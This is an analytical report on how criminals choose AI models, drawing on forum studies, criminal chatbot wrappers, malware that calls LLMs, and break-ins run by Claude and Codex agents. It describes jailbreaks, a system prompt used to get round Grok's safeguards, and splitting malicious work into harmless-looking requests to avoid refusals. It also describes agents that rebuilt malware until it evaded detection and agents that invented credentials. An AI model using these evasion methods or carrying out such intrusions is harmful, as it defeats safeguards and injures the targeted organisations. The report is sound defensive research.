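| OpenAI, October 2025 | Growing use of several models; one group's research into DeepSeek | ChatGPT versions, and which outside models the groups finally used |
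| OpenAI, February 2026 | One user's claim about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5; apparent use of Gemini for images | ChatGPT versions, and whether the claim is true |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | ChatGPT used by two groups probably based in China | ChatGPT versions, and why the groups preferred it to Chinese models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in PROMPTSPY | Whether one developer's choice resembles that of other offenders |

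## Which models do criminals discuss and prefer on underground forums?

An AI company can see which model an offender used but seldom knows why. On underground forums, where people trade stolen data, fraud methods and hacking tools, users compare models and explain their preferences. They mostly discuss ChatGPT and other mainstream products, and many seem to prefer cheap access to a strong model over a cheap model. They discuss open-weight models mainly as a way to avoid refusals, bans and monitoring. In June 2026, however, the security firm ReliaQuest reported that criminals were coming to prefer uncensored open-weight models, even though these are weaker.

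### The Cambridge archive

The largest study, by Hughes and colleagues, used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of forum posts. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They then dropped everything from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads, the last from December 2025.

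Many of those threads have little to do with AI, since one stray word was enough to include them. Software that grouped the threads by subject found 122 topics, and the researchers judged 11 of them to be about AI. Threads in these topics never exceeded 100 a month. However, the software failed to assign a topic to 44% of the threads from a set of boards devoted to AI, so it missed a lot.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. An open-weight model picked the other 2,603, which seemed to be about "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it). The researchers warn that these threads alone would be badly misleading, because coding is a small part of what forum users do with AI. The random samples showed much more interest in low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes,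 such as filling websites with generated articles to earn advertising money. A small model could probably do most of this work.

The forum users mostly talked about ChatGPT, which appeared in more threads on average than Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity or OpenAI's Codex. They showed bursts of interest in "dark AI", meaning tools such as WormGPT that sellers market for crime, but mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully. Interest in these tools declined from early 2024, and discussion moved to jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a mainstream model ignore its safeguards.

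Many users also hit their accounts' usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts, which other members resold. This suggests that they cared about price but did not switch to smaller models to save money. Premium accounts offer more messages as well as better models, so it is unclear how much of the demand was for capability.

As jailbreaks for hosted models became scarcer, forum users fell back on open-weight models. They began sharing well-established jailbreaks for models they could run offline, where no update would undo the jailbreak. But they found these models slower, much less useful and demanding to run, and the total cost could still be high even though the download was free.

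### Friction from safeguards

Hughes and colleagues had expected to criticize AI companies' safeguards but found them useful. Early jailbreaks had worked well, but after late 2024 users complained that new ones were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. The researchers argue that even safeguards that are fairly easy to get around add enough cost and trouble to stop novices from using AI for crime on a large scale, though they do not expect safeguards to stop a determined attacker. They suggest that the prices of services selling what mainstream models refuse to produce could measure how well safeguards are working.

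The complaints are good evidence that safeguards inconvenience the people who post. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because someone with a working jailbreak has a reason to keep quiet so that the AI company doesn't block it. Safeguards also matter less for ordinary programming. Hughes and colleagues note that experienced coders who use a chatbot to look up error messages may not need a jailbreak.

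### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads from a new sample of 175,290. The new sample again covers the whole period since November 2022, so the 77,395 extra threads may include older ones and don't measure growth in 2026 alone.

The main change was that forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale from January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it for the generic programming that an illegal business needs, and much less for code specific to cybercrime. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers attribute to AI companies' fairly successful efforts to block them.

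These results revise the earlier finding that forum users had adopted AI coding tools only patchily. They do not change the other main conclusions that users prefer mainstream products, skilled people benefit most, and safeguards hinder users.

The move to Claude counts somewhat against the cheapest-model claim, since people who only needed routine code could presumably have stayed with whatever free chatbot they were using. It fits the hypothesis that criminals want the most capable model, but it fits the familiarity hypothesis at least as well, since ordinary programmers were also switching to Claude at the time. The study does not establish whether the forum users chose Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

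### Mentions on other forums

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers invitation-only and vetted communities. Dupont and his colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, and selected 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Sixty-one discussed legally available AI products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of these, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, and Llama and Gemini in six each.

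Dupont and colleagues conclude that cost may be a factor but is not the main attraction of open models, which users value for having fewer restrictions and for the privacy of running them on their own machines. Users also considered open models weaker. One member of XSS, a long-established hacking forum, asked others to stop recommending local models, arguing that a home computer would never provide even 1% of the speed and power of a commercial service. Mentions of DeepSeek are hard to classify because it offers both a free chatbot and weights to download, so someone who praises it for being permissive may never have run a model at home.

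CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives ChatGPT a much larger lead. The security firm found that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model in 2025, or 6.5 times as often as the runner-up. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, ChatGPT came up less than twice as often as DeepSeek. The difference may be partly because CrowdStrike counted mentions by both criminal and non-criminal users, although its website describes the result as a count from "criminal forums".

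CrowdStrike attributes ChatGPT's lead mainly to its general popularity, and says people also use the name for language models in general. Mentions rose mostly when companies released new versions, users had opinions on how well a model worked, or a service went down. Grok's largest rise came after it produced racist and antisemitic material. Counting mentions measures discussion, and people have more to discuss when a model is new or a service fails than when a cheap model works every day.

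### ReliaQuest's case for a shift

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that frontier models still appeal to criminals who want high-quality output or deep research, but that the more durable preference appears to be shifting to uncensored open-weight models. It names Qwen, Mistral and Dolphin, a family of altered versions of other developers' models. Users like these models because they behave predictably, can run privately and do not depend on a company keeping a session open. ReliaQuest concludes that criminals want the least restrictive and most reliable model that is "still good enough for the task and cheap enough to operationalize at scale".

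ReliaQuest's account is close to the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job, but with more emphasis on restrictions. ReliaQuest does not report how many threads its analysts read or how many users preferred each kind of model. Its account also contains plenty of evidence of demand for strong hosted models, including jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT and a trade in discounted premium accounts. One poster recommended using GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 through programmes that give vetted security teams fuller access, "even if Fable 5 is smarter", arguing that the smartest model is useless if it refuses. This person was willing to give up some capability to avoid refusals, but still wanted a much stronger model than one that runs on a home computer.

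The growing supply of uncensored models makes some shift plausible. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models released between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The share of new uncensored releases built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed at about half, mainly because of Qwen. Qwen may therefore be prominent on forums partly because many uncensored versions of it are available. The number of models does not measure criminal demand, since people also download them for legal purposes.

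*Dark AI*, published in June 2026 by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground sources. More than 77% were about getting around the restrictions of public models, about three and a half times the 22% that were about uncensored models.

The comparison probably understates the use of uncensored models, because their users don't need jailbreaking advice. But BI.ZONE also tested the most popular of these models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use hacking tool. The best scripts were well structured, but critical parts were broken or only partly worked, and the worst scripts did not run. Code from jailbroken public models also usually contained errors and failed to run. Experienced users could still assemble working programs from the pieces.

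### Wanting to self-host, and doing it

Much of the enthusiasm for open-weight models may reflect what users hope to do rather than what they already do. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found people at every skill level exploring self-hosting, which means running a model on machines they control, to avoid moderation, bans and surveillance. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, with 3 to 12 months of training. They also admitted that such models "hallucinate a lot" without heavy investment. One seller of hacking tools called local hosting "more of a burden than something productive" and said that commercial models were still useful.

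The digest also cites test results from RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. Commercial frontier models consistently wrote code that compiled, at about $0.03 per software vulnerability, while the developers marked local models as "often broken". At that price, the lowest self-hosting estimate of $5,000 would pay for more than 160,000 attempts with a frontier model. An open-weight model can easily be more expensive unless the offender already owns suitable hardware or sends an enormous number of requests. Its advantage has to come from avoiding refusals and bans, or from keeping the user's activity out of a company's logs.

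Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* describes a forum thread whose participants combined Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with uncensored versions of Qwen and GLM. They gave different models different parts of a job and passed work to a more permissive model when a stronger one refused. Several complained that uncensored models invented functions and software libraries, and even people who recommended these models often used them only for drafts. Cyberoo writes that the discussion had moved on to the "optimisation of cost per useful output", which is nearly the same as the cost per success in the formula given earlier. This is only one thread, but its participants were clearly weighing price, quality and refusals together, and the models they chose included some of the strongest then on sale.

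### Why the accounts disagree

| Source | Period | Material | Main finding on model choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | Open forums; 3,203 threads read, then 575 | Mainstream products, with mass adoption of Claude for coding in 2026 |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 163 threads, some from elite forums | ChatGPT discussed most; open models valued for privacy and fewer restrictions |
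| CrowdStrike | 2025 | Mentions by criminal and other users | ChatGPT far ahead |
| Check Point Research | January and February 2026 | Selected forum discussions | Interest in self-hosting, but commercial models more productive |
| ReliaQuest | Published June 2026 | Selected posts, without counts | Shift towards uncensored open-weight models |
| BI.ZONE | Published June 2026 | More than 7,400 posts | 77% about restrictions on public models, 22% about uncensored ones |

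Publication dates explain only a little of the disagreement. ReliaQuest wrote later than CrowdStrike or Dupont and colleagues, so it could have noticed a new trend. But Hughes and colleagues followed their forums into July 2026 and saw people start using Claude. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) also found that abuse of commercial models "remains the most common route in practice", and that self-hosting was still more an aspiration than a practical option.

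Differences between forums explain somewhat more. Small-time fraudsters are prominent in CrimeBB, while ReliaQuest quotes users of a prominent Russian-language forum. People who ask for malicious code are refused more often than people who ask for website filler, so they have more reason to look for an uncensored model. But Dupont and colleagues took 45% of their threads from XSS and Exploit, two Russian-language hacking forums, and found users there who thought local models were too weak for serious work.

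Which model a criminal prefers may depend more on the task than on the forum. As an illustration, suppose a hosted model produces working code 80% of the time when it answers, an uncensored model does so 40% of the time, and an attempt costs the same on both. For a routine script that neither refuses, the hosted model is twice as likely to succeed. But if it refuses 60% of requests for malicious code, its success rate on those requests falls to 32%, and the uncensored model becomes the better choice even without counting the risk of a ban. The same person could therefore sensibly prefer Claude for most programming and Qwen for the requests Claude refuses.

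The sources also use "reliable" in two senses. ReliaQuest mostly means that a model will comply and that nobody will interrupt it. The users in Cyberoo's thread wanted code that worked. An uncensored model can comply without interruption and still write code that fails, so ReliaQuest's finding is compatible with the complaints about quality.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in method. Hughes and colleagues drew some of their threads at random, whereas analysts at ReliaQuest and Check Point Research chose which posts to present. Selected posts can show that a preference exists, but not how common it is. The evidence that criminals usually choose mainstream products is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are generally shifting to uncensored models, though a shift among people who want malicious code is quite plausible.

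### When people stop talking

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a reason to distrust all of these counts. The company collected over 22 million posts from the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for crime. It argues that criminals now need less help from public forums because they have tools they can run on their own systems. If this is right, the people most committed to open-weight models are posting less on these forums, and the counts make hosted models look more popular than they are.

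Flashpoint does not publish how many criminals run their own models or which models they run. The 22 million posts in its data include advertisements, and it describes heavy spamming on messaging channels, so the total is a poor measure of the number of users. Fewer requests for help could mean that people had moved to private systems, lost interest, or no longer found the subject worth discussing.

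Some evidence supports the last explanation. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of automated article-writing peak early and then steadily decline, and they think this may be because the methods had begun to work well. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found that posts about AI attracted unusual attention where AI was a rare subject, but where it was common they attracted no more attention than other posts. People may therefore discuss the models they use most less than other models.

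Hughes and colleagues reply that a major change would still leave traces. If criminals had found a much better way to use AI, someone would normally be selling it, or at least guides to it, and they found little sign of such a market. This argument is reasonable for open forums, where people make money by packaging tools for others, but less convincing for a skilled group that keeps its methods to itself. Dupont and colleagues also point out that some contributors are undercover security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep their cover.

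Forum posts are better evidence of why people prefer a model than of how many use it. Check Point Research examined actual operations in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) and found several criminal campaigns that had relied on Claude Code for weeks. Its earlier digest describes VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework that the company at first took for the work of a team. Files the developer had accidentally exposed showed that one person had built it with the paid version of a ByteDance coding tool, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Without those files, Check Point would not have known that the developer had used AI.

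## What runs inside criminal AI services and malware?

Malware that calls a model while it runs is easier to trace than malware that a model wrote in advance, such as VoidLink, because it has to send requests that usually include the model's name. Researchers can find that name in the malware's code or in captured network traffic. They can also trace the AI services sold to criminals when someone leaks the source code or the seller's website reveals which companies it contacts. This evidence is more direct than forum talk because it doesn't depend on what users believe or admit.

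The models that researchers have identified this way are mostly small, old or open-weight, which fits the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job. But researchers have identified only a few, and most of the malware was experimental. Customers of criminal services also rarely know which model they are paying for.

### Borrowed models under criminal brands

WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, went on sale in 2023 for about €60 a month. Its developer admitted to building it on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then, so WormGPT's customers were paying for a model far behind the frontier, but it didn't refuse their requests.

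The developer soon closed the service, but other sellers reused the name. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later chatbots that the security firm Cato Networks found on BreachForums, a forum for stolen data. One used xAI's Grok and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The Grok version was a wrapper service, a product sold as its own AI that passes requests to someone else's model. It used a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) to get around Grok's safeguards. The Mainstream's *Security researchers warn of growing threat from dark AI models* describes another version, WormGPT 4, which cost about $50 a month. Because the name has been used for models of very different tiers, a forum post praising "WormGPT" is almost no evidence of which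 model its author used.

Some sellers also lie about what they run. The seller of Xanthorox advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, combined with free open-source software. Google disabled the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox but did not say which Gemini model the service had used.

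Xanthorox was still in business four months later, when the security firm ThreatDown examined its website and those of WormGPT, Kriminal and DadGPT for *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026). The researchers read the code that each site sends to visitors' browsers, the security settings that list which outside addresses a page may contact, and the sites' domain and encryption records. They found that the companies behind the four services included Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenRouter, a broker that offers many developers' models through one account. The report concludes that most "criminal AI" is a jailbroken wrapper, a connection to a legitimate model resold at a higher price, or a scam whose sellers take the customer's money and disappear, and that models criminals have trained from scratch are "vanishingly rare".

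ThreatDown sums this up as "Criminals use the same frontier models as you." Its traces support "the same" better than "frontier", because they identify only the company, and each company offers models on several tiers. Some of the connections may not involve a model at all, since Google Cloud, for example, also hosts ordinary websites.

The sellers have a financial reason to avoid frontier models, and customers who cannot tell which model is answering cannot insist on a better one. Suppose a customer on a $50 monthly plan sends 100 requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Over 30 days, this would cost the seller $10.50 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $84 on Claude Fable 5.2, at list prices. The seller would make about $40 with the small model and lose $34 with the frontier one.

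Sellers who use stolen keys avoid this problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers regularly steal keys from badly secured open-source AI tools, which supplies a black market in resold access. In the group's survey of underground advertisements in 2025, many developers also made money by putting ads in a free version and charging more for features such as image generation or API access. Almost every notable tool was advertised as helping with phishing, which a small model can probably do well enough.

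### Inside a leaked service

The most detailed evidence about such a service comes from its leaked source code, which the Russian security company Positive Technologies analysed for a study with ITMO University in December 2026. SecurityLab's *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* ("Hackers fell for a scam too", 2026) reports that the service ran on an open Mistral model that composed its answers from publicly available articles about cybersecurity. The system prompt told the model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The seller also advertised automatic network scanning and the generation of viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service only retold public material.

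More than 4,000 people registered, and about 200 (5%) bought access. Services of this kind sell for between $60 and $700, according to the study. If each buyer made one payment in that range, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000. That would be a good return, because the seller used a free model and some web articles.

The model's size is uncertain because Mistral has released open-weight models of many sizes. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) lists "Mistral-7B" among its keywords. If that is the right version, the service ran on a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 that many home computers can run.

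This case supports only part of the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job. The model was cheap for the seller but not for the 200 customers, who had tried to buy something much more capable and got a model that was inadequate for some of the advertised tasks. We don't know why the other 3,800 or so never paid. Some may have been curious or doing research, and others may have noticed that the answers were poor.

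The customer of a wrapper service picks a brand, usually because it is advertised as not refusing requests, while the seller picks the underlying model, probably with profit in mind. Counting each customer as a criminal who chose Mistral or Grok would therefore attribute the seller's choice to the customer.

### Malware that calls a model

The developer of a malicious program does choose which model it uses. The table lists the main known malware families that call a language model while running. It includes PromptLock, although that was a research prototype.

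| Family | Date found | Model named | Tier at that date | How it reaches the model | Used in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Small hosted model, already superseded | Gemini API, with a key written into the program | No evidence of it; still in development or testing |
| LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL | June 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Mid-sized open-weight model | Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen credentials | Yes, against Ukraine |
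| PromptLock | August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Small open-weight model | A server running the model under the user's control | No; research prototype |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Gemini, version not given | Unknown | Gemini API | Probably a proof of concept |
| QUIETVAULT | 2025 | None | Depends on the victim | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Yes |
| PROMPTSPY | February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small hosted model, a generation old | Gemini API, with a key the operators can replace | Unclear; possibly in Argentina |

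LAMEHUG is the most important of these because the people who used it were not short of money. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, and describes it as the first malware Google had seen call a language model in a live operation. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts Qwen to write short Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy the victim's documents, then runs the output without checking it.

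Price is a poor explanation for APT28's choice of Qwen2.5-Coder. The group could presumably have afforded a frontier model, and if it used stolen credentials, as Google thinks likely, it wasn't paying for Qwen either. Qwen was good enough to write one-line commands, and APT28 may have had other reasons to choose it, such as keeping its requests away from a company that watches for Russian spies. The case is better evidence that attackers settle for an adequate model than that they look for the cheapest one.

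PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. The program could not yet compromise a device, and its developer had switched off the function that would install the new code and limited the number of calls to Gemini. The model's name in the code ends in "latest", which makes Google supply the newest stable release. The developer wanted an up-to-date version but chose the Flash tier, even though Google was already selling the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

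The HONESTCUE malware uses Gemini to write the code for the next stage of an infection. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that one person or a small group with limited technical sophistication was testing the malware. Since Google runs Gemini, it may well know which version HONESTCUE called, but its report does not name one.

The Slovak security firm ESET, which discovered PROMPTSPY in February 2026, found that the program used Gemini only for the minor job of keeping itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, so that the victim couldn't easily close it. The gesture for pinning an app varies between manufacturers, which makes it hard to automate with a fixed script. The program's main purpose is to give its operators remote control of the phone, which doesn't require AI. But in May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the AI component had probably been designed for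 a wider range of tasks, because it gets its goal from a separate part of the program.

It is unclear whether PROMPTSPY has ever had a victim. ESET had not detected it on any customer's device and thought it might be a proof of concept. However, ESET found a fake bank page in Spanish and a website that had probably distributed the program. These suggest that someone was preparing to use it on people in Argentina or had already done so.

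PromptLock, which ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known ransomware driven by AI, was a prototype built by academics at New York University. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe how open models carried out every stage of an attack on test machines, from examining the computer to writing the ransom note. A sample like this shows what open models can do, but it isn't evidence of which models criminals choose.

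Excluding PromptLock, only three malware families name a model in their code, and none of them names a frontier model. Analysts would have spotted a frontier model's name just as easily, so the absence of frontier models probably isn't due to what analysts could see. But three is a very small sample, and of those families only LAMEHUG has certainly been used in real attacks. QUIETVAULT has also appeared in real operations, but its developer didn't choose a model. It steals credentials and uses whatever AI tools it finds on the victim's computer to search for more, so it can end up using a frontier model if the victim subscribes to one.

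A malware sample also doesn't identify the model that helped write it. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that criminals used a model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It infers this from the style of the code, which included textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google does not believe the model was Gemini, but could not identify it. Finding a new flaw is much harder than choosing where to tap on a screen, so the criminals may have needed a much stronger model. If so, analysts can most easily identify the models that do the simplest work.

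### Why a small model is enough

Programs such as PROMPTSPY and LAMEHUG send a model short, narrow questions and need answers in a fixed format. Suppose PROMPTSPY needs ten requests to pin itself, each with 3,000 tokens describing the screen and 100 tokens of reply. At list prices, this would cost $350 on 10,000 phones with Haiku 4.5 and $2,800 with Fable 5.2, a frontier model. Fable 5.2 would cost only 28 cents a phone, so price alone would not stop someone stealing from bank accounts from using it. But the thief has little reason to pay the extra 25 cents if Haiku 4.5 finds the right button.

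Speed may matter to criminals as much as price. PROMPTSPY covers the screen with a loading message while it exchanges requests with Gemini, and the longer the message stays up, the more time a victim has to become suspicious. Small models usually answer faster than large ones.

These programs can also correct many of a weak model's mistakes. After each tap, PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the new screen, and repeats this until Gemini finds visible evidence that the app is pinned. Raz and colleagues built a similar loop into their prototype, in which one request produces code and another checks the result and returns corrections. In the earlier fifty-step example, a weak model was far cheaper than a strong one when it could repeat a failed step, as it clearly can when pinning an app, but more expensive when one mistake ruined the run.

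Splitting a job into small pieces also makes refusals less likely. Raz and colleagues used no special jailbreaking techniques, because each request looked legitimate on its own and the model never received the whole plan, though they still got a few refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that HONESTCUE's prompts would not seem malicious to someone who didn't know their purpose. A developer who works this way has less need for an uncensored model, which may be why three of the families rely on Gemini despite its safeguards.

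The owner of a hosted model can cut off an attacker's access. Google says it disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have expected this, since its operators can send infected phones a new key. Raz and colleagues tested only open models, partly because cloud providers might suspend their accounts. ThreatDown reports that the newest malware avoids this problem by running a model on the victim's machine. Such a model has to be small, whatever the attacker would prefer, because it must fit on an ordinary computer and run without attracting attention.

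### How many uncensored models are there?

The largest count of uncensored models, more than 11,000, comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started from a small set of models and datasets they knew to be uncensored, mapped how open-weight models derive from one another, and trained software to find other models with similar connections.

ThreatDown used a simpler method in July 2026, searching Hugging Face for models whose publishers had labelled them with words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "abliterated", a technical term for much the same thing. It found 6,644 models, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Publishers added 672 of them in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026, about three times as many.

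These totals come from different counting methods, so they don't show that the number of uncensored models fell between 2025 and 2026. ThreatDown's search misses models that aren't labeled as uncensored, while the software used by Lin and colleagues could find them through related models. 10a Labs' lower figure of 3,471 covers only original releases, not the copies and conversions other people make of them.

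ThreatDown presents the models as "malicious AI", but its figures measure availability and downloads. As with 10a Labs' count, some of the users have legal purposes. One person may also download several models, and an automated system may download the same model every time it restarts. The figures are equally compatible with one in a thousand downloads leading to a crime, which would be 22,000 downloads in those 30 days, and with one in a million, which would be 22.

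ThreatDown's report describes a thriving market in paid AI services, so many criminals evidently choose them over free models that run offline. ThreatDown nevertheless argues that a criminal comparing a free model with GhostGPT, a chatbot that costs $50 a week, "has an easy decision". Paying customers may not know that the free models exist, or they may lack a suitable computer or the patience to install a model. For someone who values their time at $25 an hour, two hours of installation and troubleshooting are worth $50, the price of a week of GhostGPT. The free model should therefore appeal most to people who already have the skills or expect to use it for a long time.

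There is some direct evidence that criminals use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found them built into hundreds of malicious applications, including services that generate malicious code. Check Point Research saw forum users with hacking backgrounds install two such models, WizardLM-33B Uncensored and OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral, and ask them for ransomware, phishing kits and programs that record keystrokes. Both models date from 2023. When Check Point described these users in early 2026, much better uncensored models were free to download, so price cannot explain why they chose such old ones. The users may have been following an old guide, or their computers may not have been able to run anything better.

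## When do attackers go for a stronger model?

Malware such as PROMPTSPY uses a model for one small task at a time. Breaking into a company takes many more steps, and in 2025 and 2026 several attackers used Claude or Codex for most of them. These break-ins are the strongest evidence against the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job, because the attackers relied on leading companies' products for work that a small model might well have failed at. But researchers have named the exact model in only one of the main cases, and several of the attackers used a model that someone else paid for.

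### A novice with a stolen copy of Claude

The OALABS researchers got their logs from a friend whose server the attacker had hacked and was using to launch further attacks. The attacker gave Claude instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude then looked for weaknesses in the target's systems, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. Help Net Security reports that Claude also wrote up each successful break-in and estimated in dollars what the stolen data might be worth.

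The attacker was no expert, and once asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name. Safeguards barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to make money from the data. He usually got his answer by rewording the request.

Accounts of the case differ on how strong the model was. Help Net Security names the two agents but not their models. *Mythos Buster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, says the model was Claude Opus 4.5, three generations behind Opus 4.8, and concludes that the attacker "did not need a frontier model". OALABS's own report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex and describes both as at least one generation behind the frontier.

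The dates support a higher ranking than Flyingpenguin's, which compares Opus 4.5 with the models on sale when the blog post appeared. The attacker broke into a software developer's server on February 2, 2026, and on February 16 he copied it, including the developer's Claude installation, to his own server. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest Opus model at the time of the break-in and eleven days out of date when the attacker made his copy, so it was then a frontier model or very close to one. Any break-ins closer to June are weaker evidence that attackers use frontier models, because Anthropic had released several better models by then.

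The attacker may not have chosen Opus 4.5, because he took over an installation that a developer had set up. His files also included archives of other stolen Claude installations, so he apparently made a habit of using whatever his victims had. He did choose Claude over the other agent for almost everything, but both were strong products, and he seems to have paid for neither.

OALABS thinks that a less restrictive model such as Kimi, a large open-weight model from Moonshot, could probably have done the same work. Flyingpenguin argues that even Qwen 3.6 running on the attacker's own computer would have been enough. Neither tested this with a novice and the same 14 companies. Any model the attacker used would have had to turn two words into a plan and notice its own mistakes, because he could not correct it. Kimi might have managed that, but a model small enough to run on a home computer is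 less likely to have done so.

### Espionage and extortion

State hackers have also used a model to do most of the work of a break-in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding the most valuable databases, writing attack code and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

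Few of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered. A weaker model would presumably have made more of these errors, and with so few human checks, more of them would have gone unnoticed. Anthropic argues that the campaign depended on abilities that models lacked, or barely had, a year earlier.

Anthropic does not name the version of Claude, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a frontier model. The group could presumably have run a Chinese open-weight model privately, but it sent thousands of requests to an American company, which detected the campaign, banned the accounts and published its findings. The group most likely took that risk because it needed Claude's capability, though the hackers may simply have been used to Claude Code.

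Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several later intrusions. It links one group, which it calls GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 used Claude to build phishing sites, run commands inside victims' networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

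A weaker model might have been enough for the rebuilding, because a failed attempt wasted only tokens and the agents could see whether each new version worked. It would have been less suitable for work inside a ministry's network, where a mistake can alert the defenders. The group also spent several days working out the design of a stolen vision system for military drones, and that work probably required a more capable model than phishing did.

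In one breach by GTG-50014, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and relied on Claude to make sense of them. A fixed script would not have worked because every victim's systems are different, and an operator who doesn't understand a system cannot tell when a weak model has misread it. For bulk work, one affiliate used ordinary software to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that developers had left in the code.

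The hacktivist, GTG-50029, was one French-speaking person who used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. Claude helped develop and debug an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and worked on at least four sites. It also helped build a search engine that exposed people affiliated with a political movement, using tens of millions of records from this and earlier breaches. A patient programmer could probably have built the search engine with a small model's help. A weaker model would have been most likely to fail at the WordPress attack.

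| Case | Model named | How the attackers got access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS case, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | Stolen installation of Claude | At least 14 companies breached |
| Chinese state group, 2025 | None; Claude Code | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | A small number of about 30 targets breached |
| GTG-20006 | None; Claude | Not disclosed | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail stolen from at least eight |
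| GTG-50014 | None; Claude | Partly victims' API keys | One breach exposed data from thousands of client organisations |
| GTG-50029 | None; Claude | Stolen API keys | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Anthropic says only that its September cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so any of the three GTG groups could have used a small model for some of its work or an Opus model throughout.

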